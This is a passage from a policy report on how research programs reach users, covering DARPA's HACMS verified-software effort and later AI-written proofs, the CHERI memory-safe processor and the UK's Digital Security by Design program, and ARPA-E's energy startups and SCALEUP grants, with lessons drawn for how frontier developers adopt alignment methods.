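### What happened to the results

In the third phase, HACMS researchers worked with several military programs to find uses for their methods in small ground robots, self-driving kits for transport trucks, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which technologies could help, and some included a demonstration on part of the system. These studies might count as transitions under DARPA's loosest definition, although the reports didn't commit anyone to buying the technology.

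DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Its case study says the tools have also "transitioned to parts of the U.S. government" and to defense and commercial industries, but it names no product or program of record. The Little Bird stood in for a helicopter that US special operations forces fly, but neither DARPA nor Fisher and colleagues report that those forces adopted the software.

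The seL4 kernel did better. Its developers say companies use it in aerospace, autonomous aviation and internet-connected devices. CompCert is also sold commercially. But both existed before HACMS, and their success had helped persuade DARPA to fund it. The demanding trial and good publicity that HACMS gave seL4 may have helped it spread, but its later use is weak evidence that the program's own tools found a market.

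DARPA continued to fund the field, including two programs that address obstacles HACMS had exposed. Its Cyber Assured Systems Engineering program developed tools for designing this kind of protection into a system from the start. The later PROVERS program aims to let ordinary software engineers use proof tools in their normal work. The helicopter remained the agency's showpiece. Eight years after the flight, DARPA (2025) retold its story in a portfolio on protecting military systems from cyberattack.

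### Why buyers did not ask for proofs

Fisher and colleagues do not explain the outcome for each vehicle, but they describe several general obstacles, the most obvious of which was labor. At seL4's rate, proving 80,000 lines of code fully correct would take 88 person-years. This estimate is crude because kernels are unusually hard to verify and CompCert took only three person-years, but it shows why the Air Team settled for weaker guarantees on most of its code.

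Specialists were also scarce. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide, and many of the techniques still required a PhD. A contractor without these experts would have had to hire them before bidding.

Military vehicles also contain a lot of old code. The program's managers advised against verifying existing software, because it wasn't written with a proof in mind and a specialist has to work out what it was supposed to do. Splitting the old software into compartments reduces the problem, but someone still has to take apart a working system and retest it.

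Buyers had little reason to pay for proofs. They could estimate the cost of a proof much more easily than the cost of a future attack. Software companies were seldom liable for damage from their bugs, and a proof delayed a product's release. Fisher and colleagues thought that in some industries full proofs would probably always be too expensive unless regulators or insurers required them or companies feared lawsuits.

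Companies did adopt weaker methods that fit their engineers' routines. Facebook built a tool called Infer that could check a code change in less than ten minutes. Engineers had to fix whatever it found before submitting the change. Infer could rule out only a few kinds of error, but Facebook controlled both the tool and the rule that made engineers use it. At Amazon, an engineer who wanted colleagues to try a formal method presented it as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code," partly to avoid putting them off.

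### Proofs written by AI

AI is well suited to writing proofs because an error does little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that if a model produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. The checker is small enough for people to verify separately. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found in an early trial of Anthropic's coding agent that the agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human to manage the project.

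In October 2026 Anthropic and the startup Theorem published a much larger result. They had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, they turned the expected result into a specification that the program must finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them.

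The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) has fifteen authors. If all of them had worked full time for four weeks, that would be little more than one person-year, not counting the cost of running the model or any earlier work on tools. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq. That is about 2,000 times as many lines as the original seL4 proof.

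These proofs cover much less behavior than seL4's, so the difference in labor is larger than it would be for equivalent proofs. A library can pass without crashing and still give wrong answers. The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach, and they assume a program that does one thing at a time on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Claude also had to fix bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

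A Google DeepMind project came closer to the depth of seL4's verification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal. Among other properties, they proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the code as Signal's developers wrote it, which weakens the old advice against verifying existing software. They also apply to the machine code that a processor runs, so there is no need to trust a compiler.

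Most military and commercial computers don't use either of the two processor designs that are simplest to verify. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues listed a reliable model of x86, a common processor type, among the field's unsolved problems. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, from a project that combined AI models with expert guidance.

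Experts still matter in these projects. Nickolai Zeldovich, who worked on Anthropic's project, and Tej Chajed, who worked on DeepMind's, had both helped build a verified file system in 2015. People also have to get the specification right. DeepMind's agents generated 6.5 million lines of proof, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the checker takes as given, more than twice the length of seL4's code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modeling have become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Their company sells verification services, but the HACMS helicopter supports their argument, since its developers had a proven kernel and still lacked a proof about the aircraft.

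### Adoption a decade later

HACMS would be easier to revive than most shelved prototypes. The quadcopter's code and the seL4 kernel are both open source, and the kernel's developers still maintain it. Unlike DARPA's diamond plates, the software does not depend on a factory staying open. It does need maintenance, because any change to verified code can require a change to the proof, but AI can now do much of that work.

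The people who work on a program can also carry its ideas forward. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when ARIA published *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). That document cited HACMS as a precedent that AI might make faster and cheaper to follow.

Still, the cost of proof cannot fully explain why no purchase program is known to have adopted the helicopter's software. The seL4 group had already done the most expensive proof, and anyone could reuse it. The kernel's developers claimed that engineers could build systems like the helicopter's for less than the cost of traditional testing. If they were right, the helicopter had already largely overcome the obstacle that cheaper proofs would remove. A buyer would still have had to reorganize the old software, retest the aircraft and find the money in a budget to fix a weakness that no enemy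 had yet exploited.

AI may increase demand for software verification as well as reduce its cost, because it also helps attackers. Anthropic justified its verification project by arguing that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so the usual defenses are no longer enough. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes a similar case, though Galois sells this kind of work. So far, the evidence of demand comes mainly from technology companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose the software they verified, and neither was filling a military order.

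Fisher and colleagues hoped in 2017 that military agencies would start to require proofs in their contracts. Companies would then have to learn to write proofs to win the work, and could apply that skill to civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. Requiring a proof would have been a large demand on a contractor in 2017, but it is a smaller one now, at least for properties as simple as the absence of crashes.

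## CHERI: a safer processor design that chip makers must choose to build

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor design that stops programs from reading or writing memory they aren't allowed to use, an error that attackers often exploit to take over computers. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, have developed it with DARPA's support since 2010. Boeing's engineers could install the HACMS software on the helicopter themselves, but CHERI reaches users only if a chip maker builds it into the chip and software companies adapt their programs. By the official count, the British government and private companies put about £340 million into the technology between 2019 and 2025, and at the end of that period no finished product on the market used it.

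### How a capability stops an overflow

A program stores its data in numbered memory cells and uses pointers to find it. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number, the address of a cell. C and C++, the languages most operating systems are written in, let a program add to that number and then write to whatever cell has the resulting address.

CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) describes the format, which takes 128 bits instead of 64. A capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it lets the program reach, and the program's permissions there, such as reading but not writing. One extra bit records whether the capability is valid. The processor checks all of this every time the program uses the capability.

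Suppose a program sets aside cells 1000 to 1015 for a user's name, and cell 1016 records whether the user is an administrator (1 for yes, 0 for no). The programmer has forgotten to limit the name's length. An attacker enters 16 letters followed by a character with the value 1.

| Step | Ordinary processor | CHERI processor |
|---|---|---|
| The program gets space for the name | It receives the address 1000 | It receives the address 1000, the bounds 1000 to 1015 and permission to write |
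| It stores the first 16 characters | They fill cells 1000 to 1015 | They fill cells 1000 to 1015 |
| It stores the 17th character | The processor writes 1 into cell 1016 | The processor finds that 1016 is out of bounds and stops the program |
| Outcome | The attacker is now an administrator | The program crashes |

The attacker can still interrupt the service, but no longer takes it over. The attacker also cannot make up a capability with wider bounds, because a program can create a new capability only by narrowing one it already has. If the program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor marks the capability as invalid.

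Bounds do not catch every memory error. A program may release a block of memory and later use it by mistake, after another part of the program has stored something there. The old capability still has correct bounds, so the system has to find and revoke it, which takes extra work.

Programmers can also use capabilities to divide one program into sealed compartments, much as the HACMS team isolated the helicopter's camera software. Research on this use is less advanced.

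### From DARPA to Morello

DARPA first funded CHERI through CRASH, a program to redesign computers with security built in. Turner (2026), in *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor*, puts CRASH's budget at $100 million and says the program also produced Dover Microsystems' CoreGuard, which checks each instruction a processor runs against security rules. In 2014 the Cambridge team began working with Arm, the British company that designs the processors in nearly all smartphones.

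In January 2019 the British government announced Digital Security by Design, a program to take CHERI from research to industry. It offered £70 million and expected at least £117 million from companies. The centerpiece was Morello, a prototype board with a full-size Arm processor that includes CHERI. ITPro's *UK gov awards £10 million to cutting-edge security-by-design projects* reported £36 million for Arm's five-year project to build it. Arm launched the board on 20 January 2022, according to the University of Cambridge (2022). The program then gave boards and grants to universities and companies so they could try their own software on them.

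The program ended in 2025. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for the public research funder, gives these sums:

| Source | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Security by Design | £70m | Arm's prototype, university research and company trials |
| Other British government bodies | £30m | More boards and trials, and defense projects |
| Arm, with smaller sums from others | £102m | Mainly Morello |
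| Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others | £132m | Their own related research |
| Companies in funded projects | £4m | Their share of the project costs |

Industry's £238 million is twice the target, but more than half of it is companies' spending on their own related research. UKRI counts such spending if the program prompted it. The evaluators had no comparison group, so they could not measure how much the companies would have spent anyway. Arm's contribution is firmer evidence of interest because it went into building the prototype.

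### What CHERI would prevent, and what it costs

Advocates often say that memory errors cause about 70 percent of software vulnerabilities. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) treats this figure as a claim. UKRI's evaluation gives the share of those errors that CHERI stops as 70 percent in one passage and 100 percent in another. The higher figure relies on compartments as well as bounds. Together these figures imply that CHERI would have stopped between 49 and 70 percent of all past vulnerabilities. Attacks would probably fall by less, because attackers can look for other kinds of bugs.

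The evaluation also repeats a claim that CHERI could have prevented most of the disruption in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. CHERI would have caught the bad memory access by stopping CrowdStrike's program. But that program ran inside the core of the operating system, so stopping it would have crashed the computer anyway unless engineers had already isolated it in a compartment.

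CHERI slows programs down mainly because capabilities are twice as large as pointers. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, typically in 64-byte blocks. Each block holds eight pointers but only four capabilities. A program that follows long chains of pointers therefore slows down more than one that processes a large image. Morello's speed is uncertain evidence of how fast a commercial CHERI chip would be, because Arm built Morello as a prototype and never tuned the design for sale.

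Software alone can provide similar protection, but it uses more computing resources. *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026) cites estimates that Fil-C, which makes C programs memory-safe on ordinary chips, needs between one and four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory.

Most programs need few changes to run on CHERI. Teams in the British program changed less than 0.1 percent of their code, according to UKRI. At that rate, a defense project that moved about 200,000 lines to Morello would have edited fewer than 200. But a phone's operating system and apps can total billions of lines, and the same rate could mean editing up to a million lines for every billion. Engineers also have to find those lines and retest the code around them.

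### Why Arm stopped at the prototype

According to the program's business case, CHERI would reach users when Arm included it in a standard processor design and the makers of the main phone and computer operating systems supported it. By 2025, RSM considered this route "not likely in the medium term".

RSM had already studied the obstacles for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024). Many of the people it interviewed had taken part in the program, and few companies answered its survey. The study is therefore better at explaining why the firms closest to CHERI hesitated than at showing how common each obstacle is.

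One obstacle is that chip makers will not build a processor until there is software for it, and software companies will not write that software until the processor exists. Digital Security by Design was meant to solve this problem by paying for both a board and programs to run on it. It delivered both, but Arm still did not make a commercial version. Part of the problem remained, because a phone developer cannot sell apps for a research board that costs about $10,000. But RSM's account of Arm's position suggests that weak demand mattered more.

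Developing a processor for phones takes 200 to 300 engineer-years, or hundreds of millions of dollars. Every feature also takes up space on the chip, and CHERI would compete for that space with better cameras, longer battery life, gaming and AI. RSM found it unlikely that Apple, Google or Microsoft would ask for CHERI in Arm's next processors. Without such a request, Arm had no economic reason to add it.

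Arm also has a cheaper alternative in its newest processors, the Memory Tagging Extension, which catches many memory errors but is not guaranteed to catch them all. A phone maker that wants better security can use it without waiting for CHERI. Arm told the evaluators that it was still interested in CHERI and was designing its own compartment technology to be compatible with it.

The outlook was better for some other industries:

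| Sector | In CHERI's favor | Against it | RSM's estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | Enormous sales | Huge body of existing software and little spare room on the chip | Unlikely in the near term |
| Small connected devices | Simple, cheap chips, often with little old software | Low profit on each consumer device | 2 to 3 years |
| Telecoms networks | Expensive equipment that needs constant security updates | Low margins and a few dominant suppliers | At least 5 years |
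| Defense | The government can ask for it as a customer | Orders of thousands or tens of thousands of chips | At least 5 years |
| Cars | A hacked car can injure people | Long product cycles and a complex supply chain | 5 to 8 years |

Long waits can put a small supplier out of business even after it has found a customer. RSM heard of companies that developed new car technology and signed agreements to supply it, then closed before the cars went on sale.

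### Safety for people who did not choose the chip

Buyers rarely know which processor designs are secure. Many consumers worry about cyberattacks, but few will pay extra for protection. Telecoms companies understand the danger better, but their margins limit what they can spend. As one person told RSM, "we cannot provide security in a business that doesn't make money".

RSM also found that the people who suffer from security breaches are usually not the ones who choose the security features. Suppose CHERI added £2 to the price of a home router and prevented, on average, £5 of damage over the router's life, £1.50 of it to the owner and £3.50 to strangers, because criminals use hijacked routers to attack other people. CHERI would be worth building. But an owner who knows nothing about chips would pay nothing for it, and even a fully informed owner would pay at most £1.50, which is less than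 the £2 it adds to the price. Economists call the strangers' share an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the sale.

This limits what publicity can achieve. DSIT's study recommended persuading senior executives that CHERI pays for itself. That could work for a telecoms operator, which bears much of the cost of updating its equipment for years. It is less likely to work for a company that sells cheap routers and bears none of the damage. To influence that company, the government would have to change the price, buy the safer product itself or impose a legal duty.

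### Smaller chips, 2022 to 2026

While the phone route stalled, Microsoft looked for a way to fit CHERI into the cheapest processors, and it published its first results in September 2022. Its design, CHERIoT, is for microcontrollers, the small chips inside devices such as sensors and smart meters. CHERIoT also has built-in protection against the reuse of memory that a program has released (*CHERI under Fault Injection*, 2026). Microsoft made the design freely available, and the British program paid for test boards based on it, which cost £300 to £400 each.

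The first commercial version came from Codasip, a European company that announced a CHERI processor in 2023. Codasip had no grant from the program and started the work because a customer was interested. But it sells processor designs, so another company still has to manufacture the chip and put it in a product. In mid-2025 RSM expected Codasip and two other companies, SCI Semiconductor and Secqai, to have CHERI products on the market by early 2026.

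Progress has been slower than that. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* found that most activity was still in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. The Alliance exists to promote CHERI, which makes this cautious finding more credible. The assessment also found that software was maturing faster than hardware, and it listed the shortage of production chips and limited commercial demand among the main barriers.

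SCI Semiconductor is trying to supply them. In September 2026 it raised £5 million to scale up production of its ICENI chips, according to *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026). The article's headline refers to "overwhelming demand", but a company can announce demand without documenting it. Two months later, a trade press article, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026), still described the company as developing the chips.

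The British government has kept paying for CHERI's development after the prototype, a stage that ARPA-style agencies often leave others to fund. In May 2025 DSIT announced a new effort to turn CHERI into commercial products. It then commissioned a deployment program, run by PA Consulting, to bring CHERI to readiness level 8 in sectors such as critical infrastructure. Ravishankar (2026), in *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*, lists combining demand from several sectors as one of the program's goals. Combined demand matters because the defense ministry's orders alone are too small to interest a commercial chip designer at normal prices. But in 2026 the government was still looking for successes to publicize, and Finn (2026), in *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*, asked CHERI's supporters for "clear evidence-based adoption stories".

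The delay gives other solutions time to catch up. In his talk, Rebert named lower-overhead bounds checks in software and AI that translates old C code into safer languages. He argued that if AI progress levels off, CHERI will remain valuable for old code that a company depends on but cannot change. That premise looks weaker now that AI has produced machine-checked proofs that existing C libraries do not crash. AI can also help engineers adapt programs to CHERI, but someone still has to pay for the chip.

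### Arm and the frontier developers

Frontier developers have a position in AI much like Arm's in phones. RSM estimated that CHERI would reach about 60 percent of the mobile market if any two of the three main operating-system companies adopted it. A few frontier developers could likewise bring an alignment method to most users of advanced AI. Arm's case also shows that a company's support for research doesn't guarantee that it will use the technology in its products. Arm helped design Morello, put tens of millions of pounds into it and praised the result, then left CHERI out of its commercial processors.

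The externality matters more for some alignment methods than for others. Customers can quickly notice when a model follows instructions more reliably, so a developer can expect to earn back the cost of a method that achieves this. A method that reduces a small risk of the model helping someone sabotage a power grid mainly protects people who never bought the product. If that method also makes the model slower, it will compete with features that customers want, as CHERI did with cameras and batteries.

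A frontier developer has less need to wait for others, though, because it trains its own models and controls much of the software around them. This makes it more like Samsung, which designs chips and builds the phones that use them, than like Arm. RSM thought companies like Samsung could adopt CHERI more easily because they can decide internally, provided that their divisions cooperate. A developer can also try a new method in its next model, without the years of work that a new processor takes. It could lose customers or face lawsuits after a serious accident, so it would keep some of the benefit of preventing one. AI therefore has no close equivalent to the standoff between chip makers and software companies, but it does have a similar gap between what safety is worth to the developer and what it is worth to everyone else.

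## ARPA-E: energy startups funded in 2010 and the later scale-up grants

ARPA-E's inventions, such as new batteries and generators, can go to any company or investor that wants them, whereas CHERI depended on a few chip and software companies. Between 2009 and August 2026, the agency gave more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects (Hiar, 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*). The most detailed study follows 25 startups the agency funded in 2010. They filed patents about twice as fast as similar companies, but the study detected no business advantage.

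### Planning for a buyer

ARPA-E's program directors serve renewable three-year terms. By law they must look for ways to share costs with companies, and they can recommend ending a project that isn't working. The agency's advisers help each team with its technology-to-market plan.

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review that Congress required, found that the advice helped some teams much more than others. University researchers valued it, but companies that already had their own product development and marketing did not find it helpful. The reviewers suggested making the full plan optional and encouraging it mainly for the teams most likely to benefit.

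One program, SWITCHES, had a plan for reaching the market, but few companies were ready to take over the technology. It funded 14 projects on power transistors made from materials such as gallium nitride and diamond, which can handle higher voltages than silicon. Completing a technology-to-market plan was one of the program's four main tasks. The reviewers praised its managers, who contacted each project at least ten times a year and cancelled two within two years. But most major manufacturers had stayed out, and the National Academies warned of a lack of "catchers", companies able to make the devices if the research succeeded. The manufacturers had good reasons to wait, since silicon is cheap and has established suppliers, while the new devices needed very expensive tooling and might take a decade to earn a profit.

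The agency's staff has also changed. Its first employees had worked with energy startups and venture capital. A second National Academies review, published in August 2026, found that a large majority of program directors had never held a role at a startup. Lowry (2026) adds in the review's announcement, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, that hiring had shifted toward people from national laboratories and people late in their careers.

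ARPA-E also funds ideas early, typically at readiness levels 2 to 4 and for about three years, while energy technologies usually take decades to spread. Most of the successful DARPA products in Richardson's study were at level 6 or higher at the handover, so an energy startup probably has further to go after its grant ends than a typical military contractor.

### The cost of a first factory

ARPA-E's spending averages about $2.5 million per project. That can pay for research and a prototype, but a company that wants to sell batteries or building materials also has to manufacture them.

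| What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|
| An average ARPA-E project | $2.5 million |
| A grant toward AeroShield's pilot factory for window insulation | $14.5 million |
| A grant toward Sila's battery-materials factory | Up to $100 million |
| Federal loan guarantees for five large solar plants, average per plant | $920 million |
| Natron Energy's planned battery factory | Nearly $1.4 billion |

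The grant figures come from the Department of Energy (2024), and Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) gives the total for the solar plants. ESS News' *US sodium ion specialist Natron Energy ceases operations* (2025) describes Natron's planned factory, which would have cost as much as about 560 average ARPA-E projects. That factory was unusually large, and the grants cover only part of what AeroShield and Sila had to spend, but even a pilot factory costs several times the average research award.

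Venture capital is a poor match for this stage. Venture investors invested heavily in clean technology between 2006 and 2008, then largely withdrew when returns were low. Energy hardware took longer and cost more to develop than the software and medical products they knew, and it had to compete with established ways of producing the same electricity or fuel. Arunava Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, told Physics Today that software can return six times an investor's money in five years.

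The government has sometimes paid for full-scale demonstrations, with mixed results. All five solar plants were still running in 2020. Of five projects to capture carbon from fossil-fuel plants, only the smallest succeeded. Solar power had benefited from decades of research, tax credits and consistent policy, while carbon capture suffered from technical trouble, cost overruns and uneven government support.

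American teams also have less freedom than other inventors to use another company's factory, because products based on inventions that ARPA-E funded must be substantially manufactured in the United States. The agency could enforce this rule better, according to an audit by the department's inspector general, DOE OIG (2026). The rule keeps the benefits of public research in the country, but it probably narrows the choice of manufacturers. Almost all of the world's capacity to produce sodium-ion batteries, the kind Natron made, is in China, Latitude Media reports.

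### The 25 startups of 2010

To find out whether ARPA-E's help made a difference, researchers needed to know how similar companies did without it. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, assembled a list of 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. They sorted them into four groups:

- 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010;
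- startups that ARPA-E rejected that year but publicly "encouraged";
- startups funded in 2010 by the Energy Department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, a much larger office that plans its research around existing technologies;
- all the other startups.

The researchers counted the successful patent applications that each company filed from 2011 through 2014 and the venture capital it raised from 2011 through 2017. They also checked whether it had been acquired, whether it had gone public, and whether it was still in business in December 2019. Acquired startups counted as survivors.

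The startups that ARPA-E funded already differed from the others before they received funding. Of its 25 startups, 56 percent had filed a patent and 56 percent had raised venture capital, compared with 38 percent and 18 percent of rejected applicants. Energy storage companies made up 36 percent of ARPA-E's startups but 6 percent of the full sample. A simple comparison would therefore make strengths the startups already had look like effects of ARPA-E funding.

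The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, then repeated the analysis on 238 companies, including 23 of ARPA-E's, matched by field, age, and whether they already had patents or venture capital. The table gives the results for the matched companies, calculated from the paper's coefficients. Each number is the ratio of a group's result to that of the other startups, so 2 means twice as much and 0.5 means half. The last two rows are ratios of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

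| Outcome | ARPA-E startups | Rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 2.2 | 0.6 (could be chance) |
| Venture capital raised | 1.9 (could be chance) | 0.1 |
| Odds of a sale or stock listing | 0.7 (could be chance) | 0.2 (borderline) |
| Odds of survival | 1.4 (could be chance) | 0.3 |

The patent result is the strongest. ARPA-E's startups filed for patents at about four times the rate of the other startups, or about twice the rate after adjustment for earlier patents and venture capital (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2). Startups funded by the renewable energy office had no such advantage, so public money alone does not explain the difference. Rejected ARPA-E applicants had no such advantage either, which suggests that the companies that apply are not simply more inventive than the rest.

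ARPA-E may still have picked the more inventive applicants, since its program directors rely heavily on their own judgment and may notice promise that doesn't show in earlier patents and funding. The directors may also encourage startups to file more patents on the same work, because the agency celebrates patents and a director can recommend ending a project. Norm Augustine, who led the National Academies committee that proposed ARPA-E, told Physics Today that some organizations file four or five patents where one would do.

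### What the business results can support

With a sample of 25, the study could easily have missed a large difference in business success between ARPA-E's startups and similar companies, though it is often summarized as finding that ARPA-E's startups did no better. The matched ARPA-E startups raised an estimated 1.9 times as much venture capital as the others, almost as large a ratio as for patents, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.1. With this much uncertainty, the ratio would have had to be about 2.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

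The estimate also depends on which companies are compared, since the ratio was only about 1.05 across all 1,287 companies. Goldstein and colleagues called the result tentative and hoped that others would repeat the study with more companies. The result is reasonable evidence that ARPA-E did not remove the funding gap, but weak evidence that ARPA-E had no effect on the gap.

The rejected applicants did much worse than ARPA-E's startups at raising money. One possible explanation is that ARPA-E attracts companies that would normally do badly because their plans are unusually risky or expensive, and that its support brought the winners up to the average. Another is that the agency turned down the weaker companies. The researchers doubted that selection explained the whole difference, because the rejected applicants were relatively strong, the analysis adjusted for earlier patents and funding,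 and ARPA-E tends to prefer uncertain projects.

The comparison may also understate how well rejected applicants raised money. The comparison group came from a list of 100 projects that ARPA-E had published online, about 18 percent of the 565 applications it rejected. Applicants agreed to be listed to help them make useful connections, and startups that already had investors may have had less reason to agree.

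*Nature Energy* corrected Goldstein and colleagues' paper on September 25, 2020, eleven days after publishing it. The corrected article's abstract gives the same main findings as the accepted manuscript. The journal corrected the researchers' related policy brief the same day, in a separate notice titled *Author Correction* (2020).

David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, objected that the study missed some of the agency's best results because it left out startups that grew out of university projects after an award, such as the battery company QuantumScape. He also found $230 million in venture capital that the researchers had not counted for the 25 startups. Adding that sum and the money raised by QuantumScape and four other companies would nearly double the study's total of $984 million. Goldstein replied that the study included only companies that already existed at the time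 of the award so that it would compare similar companies.

Adding later companies only to ARPA-E's side would make the comparison unfair, but leaving them out omits an important route from universities to startups. In the 2017 review's analysis, all 20 companies that formed after ARPA-E awards came from universities. The study therefore measures how ARPA-E affected existing startups and provides little evidence about the companies it helped to create.

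Danielson also counted more failures among the 25 than Goldstein had, and argued that a sale more often signals failure than success. A startup that gives up can usually sell its technology for much less than its investors put in. This makes the sale-or-listing measure especially hard to interpret. Danielson was not neutral, since he had moved to Breakthrough Energy Ventures, an investment firm with stakes in ten ARPA-E startups, including QuantumScape. But his objection to sales as a measure of success also counts against companies the agency had funded.

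### Money raised and products sold

ARPA-E often cites the private money that follows its grants. In 2016 it announced that 45 projects had attracted more than $1.25 billion from private investors, that 36 had led to new companies and that 60 had received further support from other government agencies. By 2026, according to the second National Academies review, its projects had led to at least 173 companies, which had raised $15.2 billion from private investors, or about $3.60 for each dollar ARPA-E had spent.

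These sums show that investors took the technologies seriously, but not that customers use them, because investors put in money in the expectation of future sales. The total also gives more weight to expensive technologies. Suppose one startup raises $300 million for a battery factory and closes before it sells much, while another raises $20 million and sells leak detectors to half the country's gas companies. The first would add fifteen times as much to ARPA-E's total, although only the second has many users.

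ARPA-E also cannot be credited with the whole sum, because over half of the 2010 startups had raised venture capital before their awards, and some would have raised further money even without the agency. Danielson has compared the $8.5 billion combined value of three ARPA-E-backed companies with the $3.3 billion the agency had spent by 2020, and loosely described the result as a 19 percent annual return on taxpayers' money. But that value belonged to the companies' shareholders and also reflected other investors' money.

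In their 2017 review, the National Academies found that about a quarter of the projects or their teams had received more funding, half had published in scientific journals and 13 percent had obtained patents. They considered these encouraging signs but concluded that six years was too short to see widespread use. They wanted ARPA-E to track its teams for at least ten years after funding ended, partly to find technologies that had passed to other companies. The review drew partly on an analysis by Goldstein, who later led the 2010 cohort study, so the review and the study are not fully independent evidence of the agency's strong patent record.

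Like the earlier study, the 2026 review found that ARPA-E's awardees gained more patents and funding than the applicants it rejected. This comparison makes selection hard to rule out, since ARPA-E may have chosen applicants who would have done better anyway. ARPA-E paid for the review, as intended under the law that ordered it. The National Academies (2026) disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members, one of whom advised an investment firm with stakes in companies that ARPA-E had funded. It kept both members because it could not find anyone else with the same experience.

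A larger study suggests that the kind of investor matters as well as the amount invested. In *The effects of corporate investment and public grants on climate and energy startups*, Kennedy, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found no significant link between public grants alone and whether startups failed or exited through a sale or stock listing. Among publicly funded startups, having corporate investors was associated with a 155 percent higher exit rate, and having other private investors with a 78 percent higher rate. Corporations may choose startups that were already likely to succeed, but they may also have factories and customers, which the SWITCHES teams lacked.

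Later grants and investment would be an equally poor measure of success for a public fund that supports alignment research, because a research group can raise money for years without any frontier developer using its method.

### The SCALEUP grants

Majumdar argued that ARPA-E's job was research that might one day support new industries, and that it was never meant to carry companies across the valley of death. He told Physics Today that "without selling, the pipeline is clogged," and said other parts of government should help create demand through carbon taxes, regulation or their own purchases.

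By then ARPA-E had begun to fund some commercialization work anyway. In September 2020 it announced the first awards from SCALEUP, a program for earlier grant winners whose technology worked and had a plausible route to market. The awards ranged from $2.5 million to $19.9 million, and ten of the 22 semifinalists had received a total of $70 million by January 2021, according to ITIF, a technology policy think tank. In its third round, in June 2024, the program gave $63.5 million to four companies. One was AeroShield, and the others were developing heat storage for industry, a new type of lithium battery, and lower-emission cement.

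Canary Media's *ARPA-E’s new focus* explains why this money mattered to companies with new kinds of products. LongPath Technologies, one of the first recipients, continuously monitors oil and gas sites for methane leaks, which can otherwise go unnoticed for months between inspections. Its co-founder Greg Rieker admitted that the service might cost a little more than inspections, but said that customers would save money by finding and fixing leaks. Demonstrations at working sites could give customers evidence of those savings. In 2024 the Energy Department conditionally agreed to lend LongPath $189 million.

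Sila, another early recipient, won its factory grant from a different federal program. Both companies therefore later received much more public support than SCALEUP could provide. The 2026 review recommended raising SCALEUP's budget from about $40 million to $120 million a year, without taking the money from ARPA-E's other work, because energy companies at this stage had few other sources of funding. Even with that increase, SCALEUP could pay for only a small share of a large factory.

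### Natron Energy

Natron Energy received $19.9 million, the largest of the early SCALEUP awards. The Californian company, founded in 2012, made sodium-ion batteries for data centers, telecoms equipment and vehicle charging stations. The batteries needed no lithium, cobalt or nickel. In April 2024 Natron began production in Holland, Michigan, at the first commercial-scale sodium-ion battery factory in the United States. Two months later the Energy Department presented the factory as one of SCALEUP's successes.

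Later that year Natron announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina that would have increased production fortyfold and created more than 1,000 jobs, but the company never built it. On August 27, 2025, its directors concluded that their search for more money had failed, according to Construction Dive, and Natron closed on September 3, eliminating about 95 jobs. In a letter to Michigan officials, quoted by Batteries News, the company said it could not find enough new funding or sales to continue.

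Fudzilla's *Natron's sodium-ion dream dies after 12 years* (2025), citing a North Carolina newspaper, reports that Natron had $25 million in orders for batteries from its Michigan factory but could not deliver them without a safety certificate from the testing company UL. Certification usually takes months, and the investors would not wait. If that account is right, Natron ran out of money at about readiness level 8. ARPA-E had helped it past the usual gap between prototype and factory, but it then met a second gap between the factory and its first large deliveries.

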